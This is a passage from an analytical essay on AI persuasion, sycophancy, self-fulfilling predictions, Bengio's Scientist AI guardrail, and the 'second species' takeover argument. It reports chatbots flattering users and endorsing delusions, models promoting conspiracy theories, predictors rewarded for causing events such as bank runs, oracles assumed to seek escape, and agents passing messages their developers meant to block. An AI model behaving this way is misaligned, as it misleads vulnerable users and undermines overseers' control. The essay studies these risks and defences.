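The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, also published in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the AI's claims and rated almost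 all true and none false.

The result suggests that believers in conspiracy theories often hadn't heard a good answer to their particular evidence. Many psychologists had thought instead that the theories met deep emotional needs and that evidence would make little difference. An AI could answer believers because it had information about obscure claims that most friends and relatives couldn't address. A later experiment by some of the same researchers found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments seem to matter more than who makes them.

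In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. The model increased belief in the theories about as effectively as it reduced it, and the ordinary version promoted them almost as readily as one whose safeguards the researchers had removed. But when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. A second, corrective conversation also reversed the new beliefs.

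Truth therefore has an advantage only if something keeps the AI truthful. This fits the British experiments, in which accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. A rule requiring accuracy would remove much of what made the false arguments effective, but it wouldn't prevent all manipulation, because a speaker can mislead people by carefully selecting true facts.

### Who supplies the aim to persuade

In all these experiments, the aim came from the researchers, who told the models which position to argue for, as a political party or a foreign government might. In the British experiments, the method of picking the most persuasive reply used a second model to predict how far each candidate reply would change the listener's mind. The second model only made predictions, but adding a rule for choosing among the replies made the combined system goal-directed, as in the waterworks example.

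This method doesn't require a large company. It raised the effect of a small model with public weights from about six points to nine, roughly the effect of a much larger version of GPT-4o. Anyone who controls a model like this can give it an aim, and the developer can't recall the model.

An AI can also influence people without aiming to. If it sincerely reports a common mistake as fact, it may convince many readers, because ordinary informative answers resemble the most persuasive ones. Kenton and colleagues list undue trust among the dangers of systems that communicate in natural language, since people can easily mistake such systems for humans.

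A pamphlet can mislead people too, but a conversation can be more persuasive than a written message. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and the figure for GPT-4.5 was 52%. A search engine usually shows several sources that may disagree, while a chatbot often gives one answer. A dishonest canvasser can also answer objections, but can visit only so many homes in an evening, while an operator can run the same AI in millions of conversations at once. Each person sees only their own conversation, so nobody else is there to object.

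### How chatbots learn to flatter

Sycophancy is researchers' term for the tendency of chatbots to agree with and praise their users. It can arise because developers train models on people's ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose users approve of 80% of answers that take their side and 60% of those that don't, whether or not the users are right. Training that favours approved answers will push the model towards agreement, even when the user is wrong. Kenton and colleagues treat this sort of error as an example of an old problem, rewarding one thing while hoping for another.

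In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so extravagantly that the company began withdrawing it within days. In two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI acknowledged that the update also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI thought this happened partly because a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened another signal that had limited flattery.

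OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. The standard measurements looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The trial was a poor safeguard because users' approval had helped cause the fault.

Flattery extends beyond that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the AI more and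 were more willing to use it again.

This last finding helps explain why the problem persists. Customers who get bad advice about a quarrel may come back for more, whereas they would soon notice bad directions and complain. A company that removed the flattery might lose users to one that didn't.

### People in crisis

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues cite the work of Cheng and colleagues when they warn that sycophancy can harm psychologically vulnerable people by endorsing dangerous beliefs or plans. Those experiments mostly concerned ordinary disputes, so they are only indirect evidence about someone who is losing touch with reality. But a chatbot could plausibly reinforce a delusion. A man might tell it that his neighbours are watching him, and it might reply that his suspicion is reasonable. He could then come back more certain and with more details, which the chatbot would work into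 its next answer. Long conversations may make this worse, since researchers have observed drift in exchanges resembling therapy.

Many people use AI in ways that could expose them to this harm. AISI reports that more than a third of people in Britain have used AI for emotional support or social contact. Having a patient listener at three in the morning probably helps some of them, and an AI that refused all such conversations would leave them without that help.

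Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) summarises their allegations. The states claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases helped people towards suicide or violence or failed to discourage them. More than a dozen private lawsuits allege similar harms. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

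The complaints are one side's account, and individual cases can't show how often a chatbot makes someone worse. Among more than a billion users, some would develop delusions or take their own lives in any year even if chatbots had no effect. People who are already becoming ill may also turn to a chatbot more often, so heavy use and illness would occur together even if the chatbot didn't cause the illness. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, since they could not ethically assign patients to an AI that encouraged their delusions. But a court may not need to know the average effect, because it can examine a particular conversation and ask whether the company should have prevented it.

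### Flattery without a flatterer

A human flatterer usually wants something, such as money or a promotion, but a chatbot can flatter without such a motive. It may have learned that agreement usually follows a user's opinion. It may instead choose its words to win approval, which would be a goal, though not one that includes harming anyone. A person in crisis would read the same words in either case. The thumbs-up ratings came from users who were mostly trying to say which answers they liked, whereas the bad examples behind emergent misalignment were deliberate.

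A book may describe a delusion like a reader's, but it can't agree with that reader. A search engine can lead someone to a forum full of people who share the belief, which may be just as harmful. The closest comparison to an AI that agrees with a delusion is a friend who agrees with everything, but friends get tired and worried, and sometimes call a relative. A doctor who encouraged a patient's delusions could lose their licence.

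A company can correct its chatbot much faster than anyone could correct a million bad friends. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour for its users with one update and began to reverse it within days. But the same central control had also allowed one badly chosen training reward to affect all of those users' conversations.

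## Predictions that change what they predict

An answer can also be a self-fulfilling prediction, which helps bring about what it predicts because people act on it. If a newspaper forecasts a fuel shortage, for example, drivers fill their tanks early and the pumps run dry. This can happen even if the forecaster is honest, has no access to the pumps and has no stake in the result.

Developers usually train forecasting machines by rewarding accuracy. A machine can become more accurate by modelling events better, but it may also do so by making events easier to predict.

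### Forecasts that people act on

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard mathematical treatment. It defines a prediction as performative if it influences the predicted outcome. In the paper's main example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. If police respond to a forecast of crime in one district by patrolling there, they may deter the criminals.

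Predictions about people often change what they predict, because people make most forecasts in order to use them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, holds that this happens whenever a prediction concerns people, which is slightly too strong, since a forecast that nobody uses has no effect. Sometimes a prediction is meant to change the outcome, as when a doctor warns a patient about a likely heart attack in the hope of preventing it.

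Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Developers adjust a model's settings, written θ, to reduce its loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that follows when people act on the predictions of a model with settings θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ). Changing θ can therefore reduce the risk by improving the predictions or by changing the outcomes.

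Putting numbers into one of their examples shows the effect. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening if the published forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is then exactly right, because publishing it makes the chance 75%. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 83%, although the event then happens only about 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast lowers the expected squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because it makes the event more certain, which reduces the error by more than being several points too high increases it.

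Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it best fits the outcomes it produces, as the 75% forecast does. Repeatedly retraining a model on new data will lead to a stable one if small changes to the model have small enough effects on people and the loss has a suitable mathematical shape. Otherwise, retraining may never reach one.

A stable forecast can still be a bad one to publish. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives the example of a student who stops studying after a model predicts a poor exam result. The poor result confirms the prediction, so retraining gives developers no reason to change it.

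### A bank run with two accurate forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance of a bank run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is 10%, few readers worry, and the chance of a run is 10%. If the forecast is 98%, most readers hurry to the bank, and the chance of a run is 98%. Both forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the event happens as often as predicted.

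The developer counts a run as 1 and no run as 0, and scores the AI by the squared difference between its forecast and the result. If the forecast and the actual chance of a run are both p, the squared error is (1 − p)² when there is a run and p² when there isn't. The expected squared error is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected squared error |
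|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.0196 |

The forecast that causes the bank run has less than a quarter of the expected error of the calm forecast. A developer who rewards the system for accuracy measured after publication therefore rewards it for causing a bank run, even though nobody gave it that goal.

The score rewards certainty, whether or not the outcome is a disaster. If a forecast of 1% would also prove accurate, its expected error would be 0.0099, and it would score better than the forecast of 98%. The system also needs a way to acquire this preference. It could be rewarded for many published forecasts of the same kind, or it could model its readers well enough to predict their reactions. Training on records from before anyone saw its forecasts would not reward it for influencing readers.

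*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) contains a different version of the bank run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate, and squared error gives no reason to prefer 90% to 10%. But a system that repeatedly changed its forecast to match the chance it had just produced could still end up at 90%. Whether it did would depend on its first forecast, and so would the customers' savings. If it started at 50%, the paper's formula gives a chance of 47.6%, and repeated corrections would bring the forecast down to 10%. If it started at 70%, the chance would be 71.8%, and the corrections would take the forecast up to 90%.

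The problem extends beyond programs that output numbers. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that we can think of generative models, including chatbots, as oracles, and that their answers can still manipulate the world.

### An oracle that learns only from unread answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", which is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so that it gets no reward for influence.

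The oracle first writes its answer. Occasionally, a random mechanism then hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward, and its operators switch it off before they read the answer. Its answer affects its reward only if nobody sees it, so its best policy is always to answer as if nobody will, and frightening a bank's customers would not increase its reward.

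Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst about the oracle, that it was arbitrarily intelligent and its goal was to escape. Even then, the oracle does not benefit from giving a manipulative answer, as long as it cannot tamper with the automatic scoring.

One test used a small neural network trained to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the predictions, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. When people saw a prediction, the company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones. For a company that would have made 6 without a prediction, publishing a prediction of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but the training gave the network no incentive to make it.

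The user therefore gets an accurate description of a world in which nobody received the advice. This matters little for a weather forecast but could matter a great deal for one about a bank. If the chance of a run is 30% when nobody reads the forecast, publishing that figure might start one. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to cause the run, but its answer includes no warning that publishing it could do so.

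The design also requires many questions, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the mechanism hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs about 50,000 questions to learn from 500. People must still check the hidden answers, even when that takes work. For example, an oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment works only if doctors test the treatment after the mechanism erases the oracle's answer. The operators also cannot replace a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

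Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This makes escape less likely but doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If an oracle names the share most likely to rise, investors may buy that share and push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking questions where naming an unlikely result could make it likely.

### Whether a better score would solve the problem

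Developers might instead look for a score that rewards honesty even when people read the forecast. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its real estimate. Squared error has this property when forecasts don't affect events.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the property fails when forecasts affect events. For every strictly proper scoring rule, some situations have exactly one self-consistent forecast, but a different forecast scores better. They also showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations, errors above 5–10% were common.

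If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. And if several forecasts would prove accurate, as in the bank run, even the improved rule makes the system prefer some of them to others.

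Another approach is to make predictors compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a zero-sum contest, in which one predictor's gain is another's loss. Making an event more certain helps every competitor predict it, so no predictor gains an advantage by doing so. The method works only if the predictors don't cooperate.

### Scientist AI

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed building Scientist AI, the system without goals mentioned earlier. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would attach probabilities to their results. Scientist AI could help scientists with their research, check the actions of AI agents, and help people build more intelligent AI safely. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, it could forecast events in an imagined world where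 it did not exist or had no effect. Like the counterfactual oracle's forecasts, these would be accurate for the imagined world but not for the real one whenever they changed what happened.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and colleagues now have the predictor estimate instead how likely an event would be if a given forecast were published. In the bank example, it would estimate a 10% chance of a run if the newspaper published 10%, and a 98% chance if the paper published 98%. Separate software, called the scaffold, would look for forecasts that remain accurate after publication and choose one by explicit rules. If the rule were to choose the less harmful forecast, the scaffold would choose 10%. If no forecast stayed accurate, it would choose one that came close.

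Something still has to choose between forecasting calm and forecasting a run, and that choice still influences events. As in the waterworks example, adding a rule to a predictor gives the combined system a goal. The advantage is that an auditor can read the rule, whereas a preference that a neural network picked up in training may be invisible.

### Separating "someone claimed X" from "X"

A language model that learns to imitate people may also imitate their goals, flattery and deception. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to explain human writing instead of continuing it. They would first put every document through a process they call contextualization.

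If a company announces that its product is safe, the training data would record that the company said so on a certain date, not that the product is safe. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) classes even the claims in scientific papers as things that somebody said.

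Most of the data would then be about what people said, so the predictor needs another way to learn about the world. Whenever it tries to explain why someone claimed X, it must consider that X may be true. If a company made the claim about its product, other explanations might be that the company wanted to sell the product or had misread its own tests. A component called the Explainer suggests explanations, and the predictor gives each a probability.

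Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to favor facts because one fact can explain many statements. If a thousand people say that a bridge is closed, its closure explains all of their statements. But a popular myth can also produce a thousand matching statements when people copy one another. The predictor would have to detect that these statements fit badly with measurements and other evidence, which will be hard where measurements are scarce.

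If the method works, a user could ask whether a claim is true and get the system's own estimate. A chatbot trained to imitate people and win their approval may instead give the answer a person would write or the one the user would like.

### Training that ignores consequences

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a starting estimate with all the evidence in a fixed dataset. The training goal has only one perfect solution, and in principle, more computing power brings the predictor closer to it.

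Consequence-invariant training means the effects of released answers never influence what the system learns. Suppose a company trained five predictors, published forecasts from each for a month, and kept the one with the best record. This would break the rule even if the company never retrained them, because it might select a predictor whose forecasts came true by causing bank runs. The company would have to choose using the original dataset instead.

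The system can still learn to predict consequences, such as what a forecast would do to a bank, and developers can correct its estimates when they disagree with the evidence. But developers must not reward the system for causing one result rather than another. They can add what happened after publication to the data for a later predictor, but only as ordinary records of events. Companies may find this restriction hard to accept, since they normally improve products by watching how customers use them.

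Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. Roughly, if two futures are equivalent under the starting assumptions, swapping them should make no difference to training. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to published forecasts. A predictor that treats up and down alike cannot push the number towards +10 from above and below, because it would also have to push it towards −10. But it could keep pushing the number back to zero, since that pattern is the same in both directions. The rule therefore prevents some kinds of steering but not all. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to verify that the rule had been followed by observing the system's answers.

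### The guardrail that withholds answers

Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of a harm its designers had specified. If the increase reached a set limit, the system would give no prediction.

Suppose the chance of a bank run is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, if the newspaper publishes nothing. Publishing a forecast of 98% would raise the odds to 49 to 1, which is 441 times as high, so any sensible limit on that increase would block the forecast. The newspaper could publish a forecast of 10% because it would leave the odds unchanged.

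Withholding an answer is not always the cautious choice. In a hospital, withholding a diagnosis could kill the patient, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each of 50 answers raised the odds of a harm by 10%, and the effects multiplied, the odds would end up about 117 times higher, even though a guardrail that allowed increases of up to 20% would have passed every answer. Developers would need a limit for the whole series as well as for each answer.

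### What Theorem 5.26 bounds

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that consistently underestimated harm could let dangerous answers through. Theorem 5.26, the main result of the 2026 paper, concerns the chance that training produces such a predictor.

Training starts from random settings and involves further randomness, so the same method could produce many different predictors. The designers choose a harm and a limit on the acceptable increase in its odds. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would exceed that limit, compared with never answering at all. Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal posterior, as measured by the training loss. The theorem then states:

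chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training could raise that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the limit would be 100% and the theorem would be uninformative.

The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R, so the average over all the groups can't be higher. Showing that C and R are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but don't prove it for any particular harm.

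They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In one illustration, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to make 100 wrong safety judgements about each of 100 users for harm to occur. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. In the talk, Bengio gave a similar example from the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 such moves, random play would succeed about once in 10^200 games.

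However, mistakes in neural networks often have a common cause. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, strengthening one internal pattern made GPT-4o give harmful answers on many subjects. If a single fault made the guardrail underrate every risk to mental health, that fault could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the relevant probability would be the probability of the fault. Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The objection therefore doesn't affect the theorem, but without independence the tiny number in the illustration is little evidence that R is small.

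According to the argument about C, training that never rewards consequences gives dangerous predictors no advantage. In Go, for comparison, winning strategies are extremely rare among random ones, but AlphaGo found them because its developers rewarded it for winning. Even without such a reward, dangerous predictors might share some feature that training does favour, though Bengio and colleagues expect any such overlap to be small.

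Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a realistic system. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

The paper also contains a simpler argument that does not use C or R. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal posterior, so it will be safe if the posterior would be safe behind the same guardrail. This argument does not cover a predictor that is still some way from the ideal. It also depends on the data containing enough information to recognise the danger, and on many individually acceptable answers not adding up to something harmful.

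### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers harm that arises because the predictor is misaligned. Besides the misuse and honest errors mentioned earlier, it excludes the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. It also doesn't cover deliberate selection of the training data, interactions between several predictors, or attacks through malicious questions.

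LawZero says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in this design. That may be true for hidden goals, but accuracy doesn't protect against misuse. Mattsson and colleagues prove a related result for a broad class of conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If an AI gives the same advice to a defender and an attacker, and the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender, then advice that always lets the defender find their best strategy also lets the attacker find theirs.

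In one example, two rivals each search one of two places for treasure. Without advice, each can expect half of it. If the AI tells only one of them, the defender, where to look, the defender can expect three-quarters. If it tells both, each can again expect half. Even a perfectly honest predictor cannot reserve its advice for the defender if it cannot tell its users apart.

The exclusion of agents matters because most commercial demand is for finished work, as the debate about tool AI showed. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that the world is demanding and building agents, and said he could have explained the connection better. In the short term, he would use the predictor to improve the guardrails that companies already put around agents they don't fully trust. The theorem would support only the claim that the predictor checking such an agent has no hidden aim,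 not that the agent itself is safe.

### Objections and replies

A system trained to be accurate might still have a goal, and instrumental convergence might then apply to it, because more computing power or a more orderly world could improve its predictions. Bengio and colleagues reply that training rewards agreement with the posterior on a fixed dataset, so seizing computers after release would not improve the system's score. This addresses the reward, but a neural network can also acquire tendencies that its training never directly rewarded. For those tendencies, Bengio and colleagues rely on the claim that dangerous predictors are rare.

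Some researchers doubt that a system's answers would reveal everything that influenced those answers. Getting a model to report what it represents internally is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues have the Explainer put its reasons into ordinary sentences, and the predictor checks whether the sentences' probabilities are consistent. They admit that this solves only part of the problem, because some internal representations may never appear in words. In the talk, Bengio made the more limited claim that, with enough data and computing power, people could trust the system when it was highly confident, though it might still answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer.

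When an audience member asked what might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the system's sentences could drift. For example, it might use "the patient is safe" to mean something slightly different from what doctors mean. He thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, and suggested comparing the system's use of language with that of an ordinary language model. Another questioner worried that attackers could plant false statements in the data. Bengio replied that the system would record doubtful statements only as things somebody had said. This should help against ordinary lies on websites, but an attacker who could change the process that sorts claims from facts might bypass this protection.

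*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on an online forum, argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. It questions whether an AI that can't model itself could still predict the world. The objection is strongest against the 2025 proposal, which imagines a world without the AI. The 2026 design has to predict the effects of its own answers, so it must represent at least that much about itself.

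But that change strengthens a point by Raymond D, a commenter on the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues. He expected a powerful hypothesis generator to form hypotheses about itself. He also thought something equivalent to lasting goals could arise wherever its picture of the world was wrong, even without hidden goals or inaccurate predictions. For example, a system that consistently overrated one kind of medicine might steer hospitals towards it for years, much as an agent with that goal would. The 2026 paper would treat scattered mistakes of this kind as honest errors, which the guarantee excludes. If they combined to cause the specified harm, the predictor would count as dangerous, and the paper's answer would again be that such predictors are rare.

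The forum post also warns that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by putting the goals in the scaffold, where people can inspect them. But whoever writes those goals must still decide what counts as harm. The paper concedes that a definition good enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But it argues that a guardrail can work with an imperfect definition, because the predictor isn't trained to pursue it.

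### A design without a full test

Scientist AI has not been tested as a whole. The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It lists what contextualization must achieve but provides no finished algorithm for it, and it defers the question of how to approximate the posterior efficiently while giving reliable probabilities. In *AI Safety* (September 2026), Lu and Bengio still described Scientist AI as a set of design requirements and presented it as one layer of protection alongside independent checks, monitoring and limits on what agents can access.

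Researchers could test some parts of the system before anyone builds the whole. They could ask a predictor whether a claim is true and whether a particular person would make it, and check that it distinguishes the two questions. They could reword or translate a question and see whether the probability changes. They could also create small, harmless situations in which a forecast affects the result, such as a game whose players see the prediction before they move. Bengio and colleagues suggest including such situations in the training data, so that the predictor learns how publishing a forecast changes the outcome.

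Bengio and colleagues do not want to start from an existing language model, because it would already have learned by imitating people. They accept that retraining one with their method could still give useful evidence. If the retrained model flattered and deceived people less than the original, that would support the design, but it would not show that C and R are small for a much more capable predictor.

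## How far the comparison with humans supports safety research

Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI because they fear what a highly capable machine with aims of its own might do. Nobody has yet built a machine as capable as the ones they have in mind, so people who share this fear often argue from what they know about humans. They compare an AI system to a dangerous person, or AI systems as a group to a new species that would put people in the position gorillas and chimpanzees are in today.

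### A dangerous person and a dangerous species

The Germanwings co-pilot belongs to the first comparison. He did terrible harm, but the harm ended with the crash, and investigators could then work out what had gone wrong and suggest improvements.

People threaten gorillas mainly by hunting them and by clearing forests for farms and mines. Someone who clears a forest may be sane, kind and reliable, and have nothing against gorillas. The second comparison therefore doesn't require anyone to be unstable. The harm comes from a more powerful group pursuing its own aims, and the weaker group may never recover.

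AI can be compared to an unreliable employee or to humans displacing gorillas, but evidence for one comparison does little to support the other. An agent that cheats on 4% of its tasks resembles the employee, but this hardly shows that machines will displace humanity. Likewise, what humans did to gorillas doesn't help a hospital decide whether to trust a chatbot. The precautions also differ. Screening and supervision might catch an unreliable machine, but machines that passed every test of reliability could still displace people if their aims made no provision for us.

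### The second species argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and humans now decide what future gorillas have. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

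AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" with better cognitive abilities appears, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
3. AI will be that species.

Step 2 assumes a lot, because a more capable species might care about people or might want things that people don't need. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) applies Russell's comparison to the narrower case of an AI that is at least as smart as the smartest human in every field, has a goal that conflicts with what almost everyone wants, and resists correction or shutdown.

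The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the argument its name in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Ngo's version has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. He claims only that all this has a significant chance of happening unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

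Ngo was most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second. If the four premises had chances of 90%, 60%, 70% and 80% (invented numbers that match his ranking), each assuming that the earlier ones are true, the chance of all four would be about 30%. So someone can think every premise more likely than not and still expect the conclusion to be false. If the chance of the second premise, that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals, were only 20%, the total would be about 10%.

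Ngo also worried that his claims about machines' goals might depend too much on treating machines like people. Humans succeeded partly because of their intelligence and partly because of their relentless drive to survive. To predict what an intelligent machine would do, we need some idea of its motives, and humans are the best example we have.

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarized the argument in two sentences, which AI Impacts quotes: advanced AIs would be like a second, more powerful species on Earth, and that is scary. He called this "very far from airtight logic" but thought it useful for explaining the risk quickly.

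### Elephants, leopards and chess players

AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not come to dominate them. Elephants and moths rarely want the same thing, so chimpanzees and leopards are a better test of whether intelligence brings dominance. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online forum post, says that leopards and lions quite often kill the chimpanzees they meet. Its author knew of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it.

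Human dominance is a single case. It may show that power rises steadily with intelligence, or that power rises sharply once a species passes some threshold. If there is a threshold, humans have already passed it, and we don't know whether there is another above us.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looked for the same pattern among people. Americans with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average intelligence, and elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than the people they represent. Grace doubts that these differences are small just because people are so similar in intelligence, since the gap between ordinary and outstanding chess players is very large.

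In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding notes that a novice has a chess rating of around 800, the highest rating any human has achieved is 2,882, and a perfect player might reach about 3,600. The best human is therefore about 2,100 points above a novice but only about 700 below perfect play. This counts against the common picture that human abilities all fit into a narrow band with an enormous space above it.

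But by Vinding's figures, a gap of 700 points would still leave the weaker player winning only about 1.5% of the time. If machines had a similar advantage in business or war, it would be little comfort that they could not improve much on human ability.

Chess also exaggerates the advantage of intelligence, since both players start with the same pieces and luck plays almost no part. In a real conflict, one side may start with an army and the other with nothing. A commenter on the forum post adds that the cleverer side can lose even a fair contest. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver makes it impossible to swerve and lets the other see this, a clever opponent who wants to live will swerve and lose.

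### Culture and shared knowledge

A more serious objection concerns step 1. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what other people have discovered and from being able to trade and communicate with them.

Vinding points out that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. People pulled ahead by developing symbolic language and improving on their ancestors' tools. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences and argues that nobody can repeat them. A machine could greatly improve human science, but it could not repeat the step from no science to some.

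If culture made humans dominant, a machine would need more than a powerful mind to overtake us. Grace argues that an AI twice as clever as any person would not have technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, and even the mathematician John von Neumann could not have done that work quickly on his own. An AI's power would also depend on what society let it do. If it could not own property or hold office, and its owner kept everything it earned, it might do brilliant work for years without gaining much control.

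However, AI systems can also accumulate and share knowledge. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an earlier report by Carlsmith, notes that agents other than humans could also form groups and invent technology. Commenters on the forum post add that it takes 20 or 30 years to train a human expert but perhaps only minutes to copy an AI. A model doesn't age, and one that knew every field would not have to wait years to apply a medical discovery to chemistry. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at using existing knowledge and coordinating with one another. If so, the culture objection corrects the explanation of human success but may leave AI in an even stronger position.

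The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed a little of this ability when they exchanged messages that their developers had meant to prevent. But most current models do not learn permanently from a conversation, so much of what one copy works out is lost unless someone saves it. People can also use what AI discovers, as when doctors prescribe a drug that an AI designed, whereas chimpanzees gained nothing from the invention of the rifle. The forum post's author accepts that AI may become far better than people at accumulating knowledge, but is not sure this would matter as much as the difference between accumulating knowledge and hardly doing so.

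### Understanding and steering the machines

Vinding also rejects the idea that advanced AI would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they cannot understand anything abstract. People can understand abstract ideas, and their knowledge of physics, economics and game theory applies to machines as well. For example, we know that computers orbiting different stars could not exchange messages faster than light.

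The comparison with humans is a good reply to anyone who thinks advanced AI would be beyond all human understanding, but people often need to understand the details. For example, an auditor who understands every common kind of fraud can still miss a false invoice.

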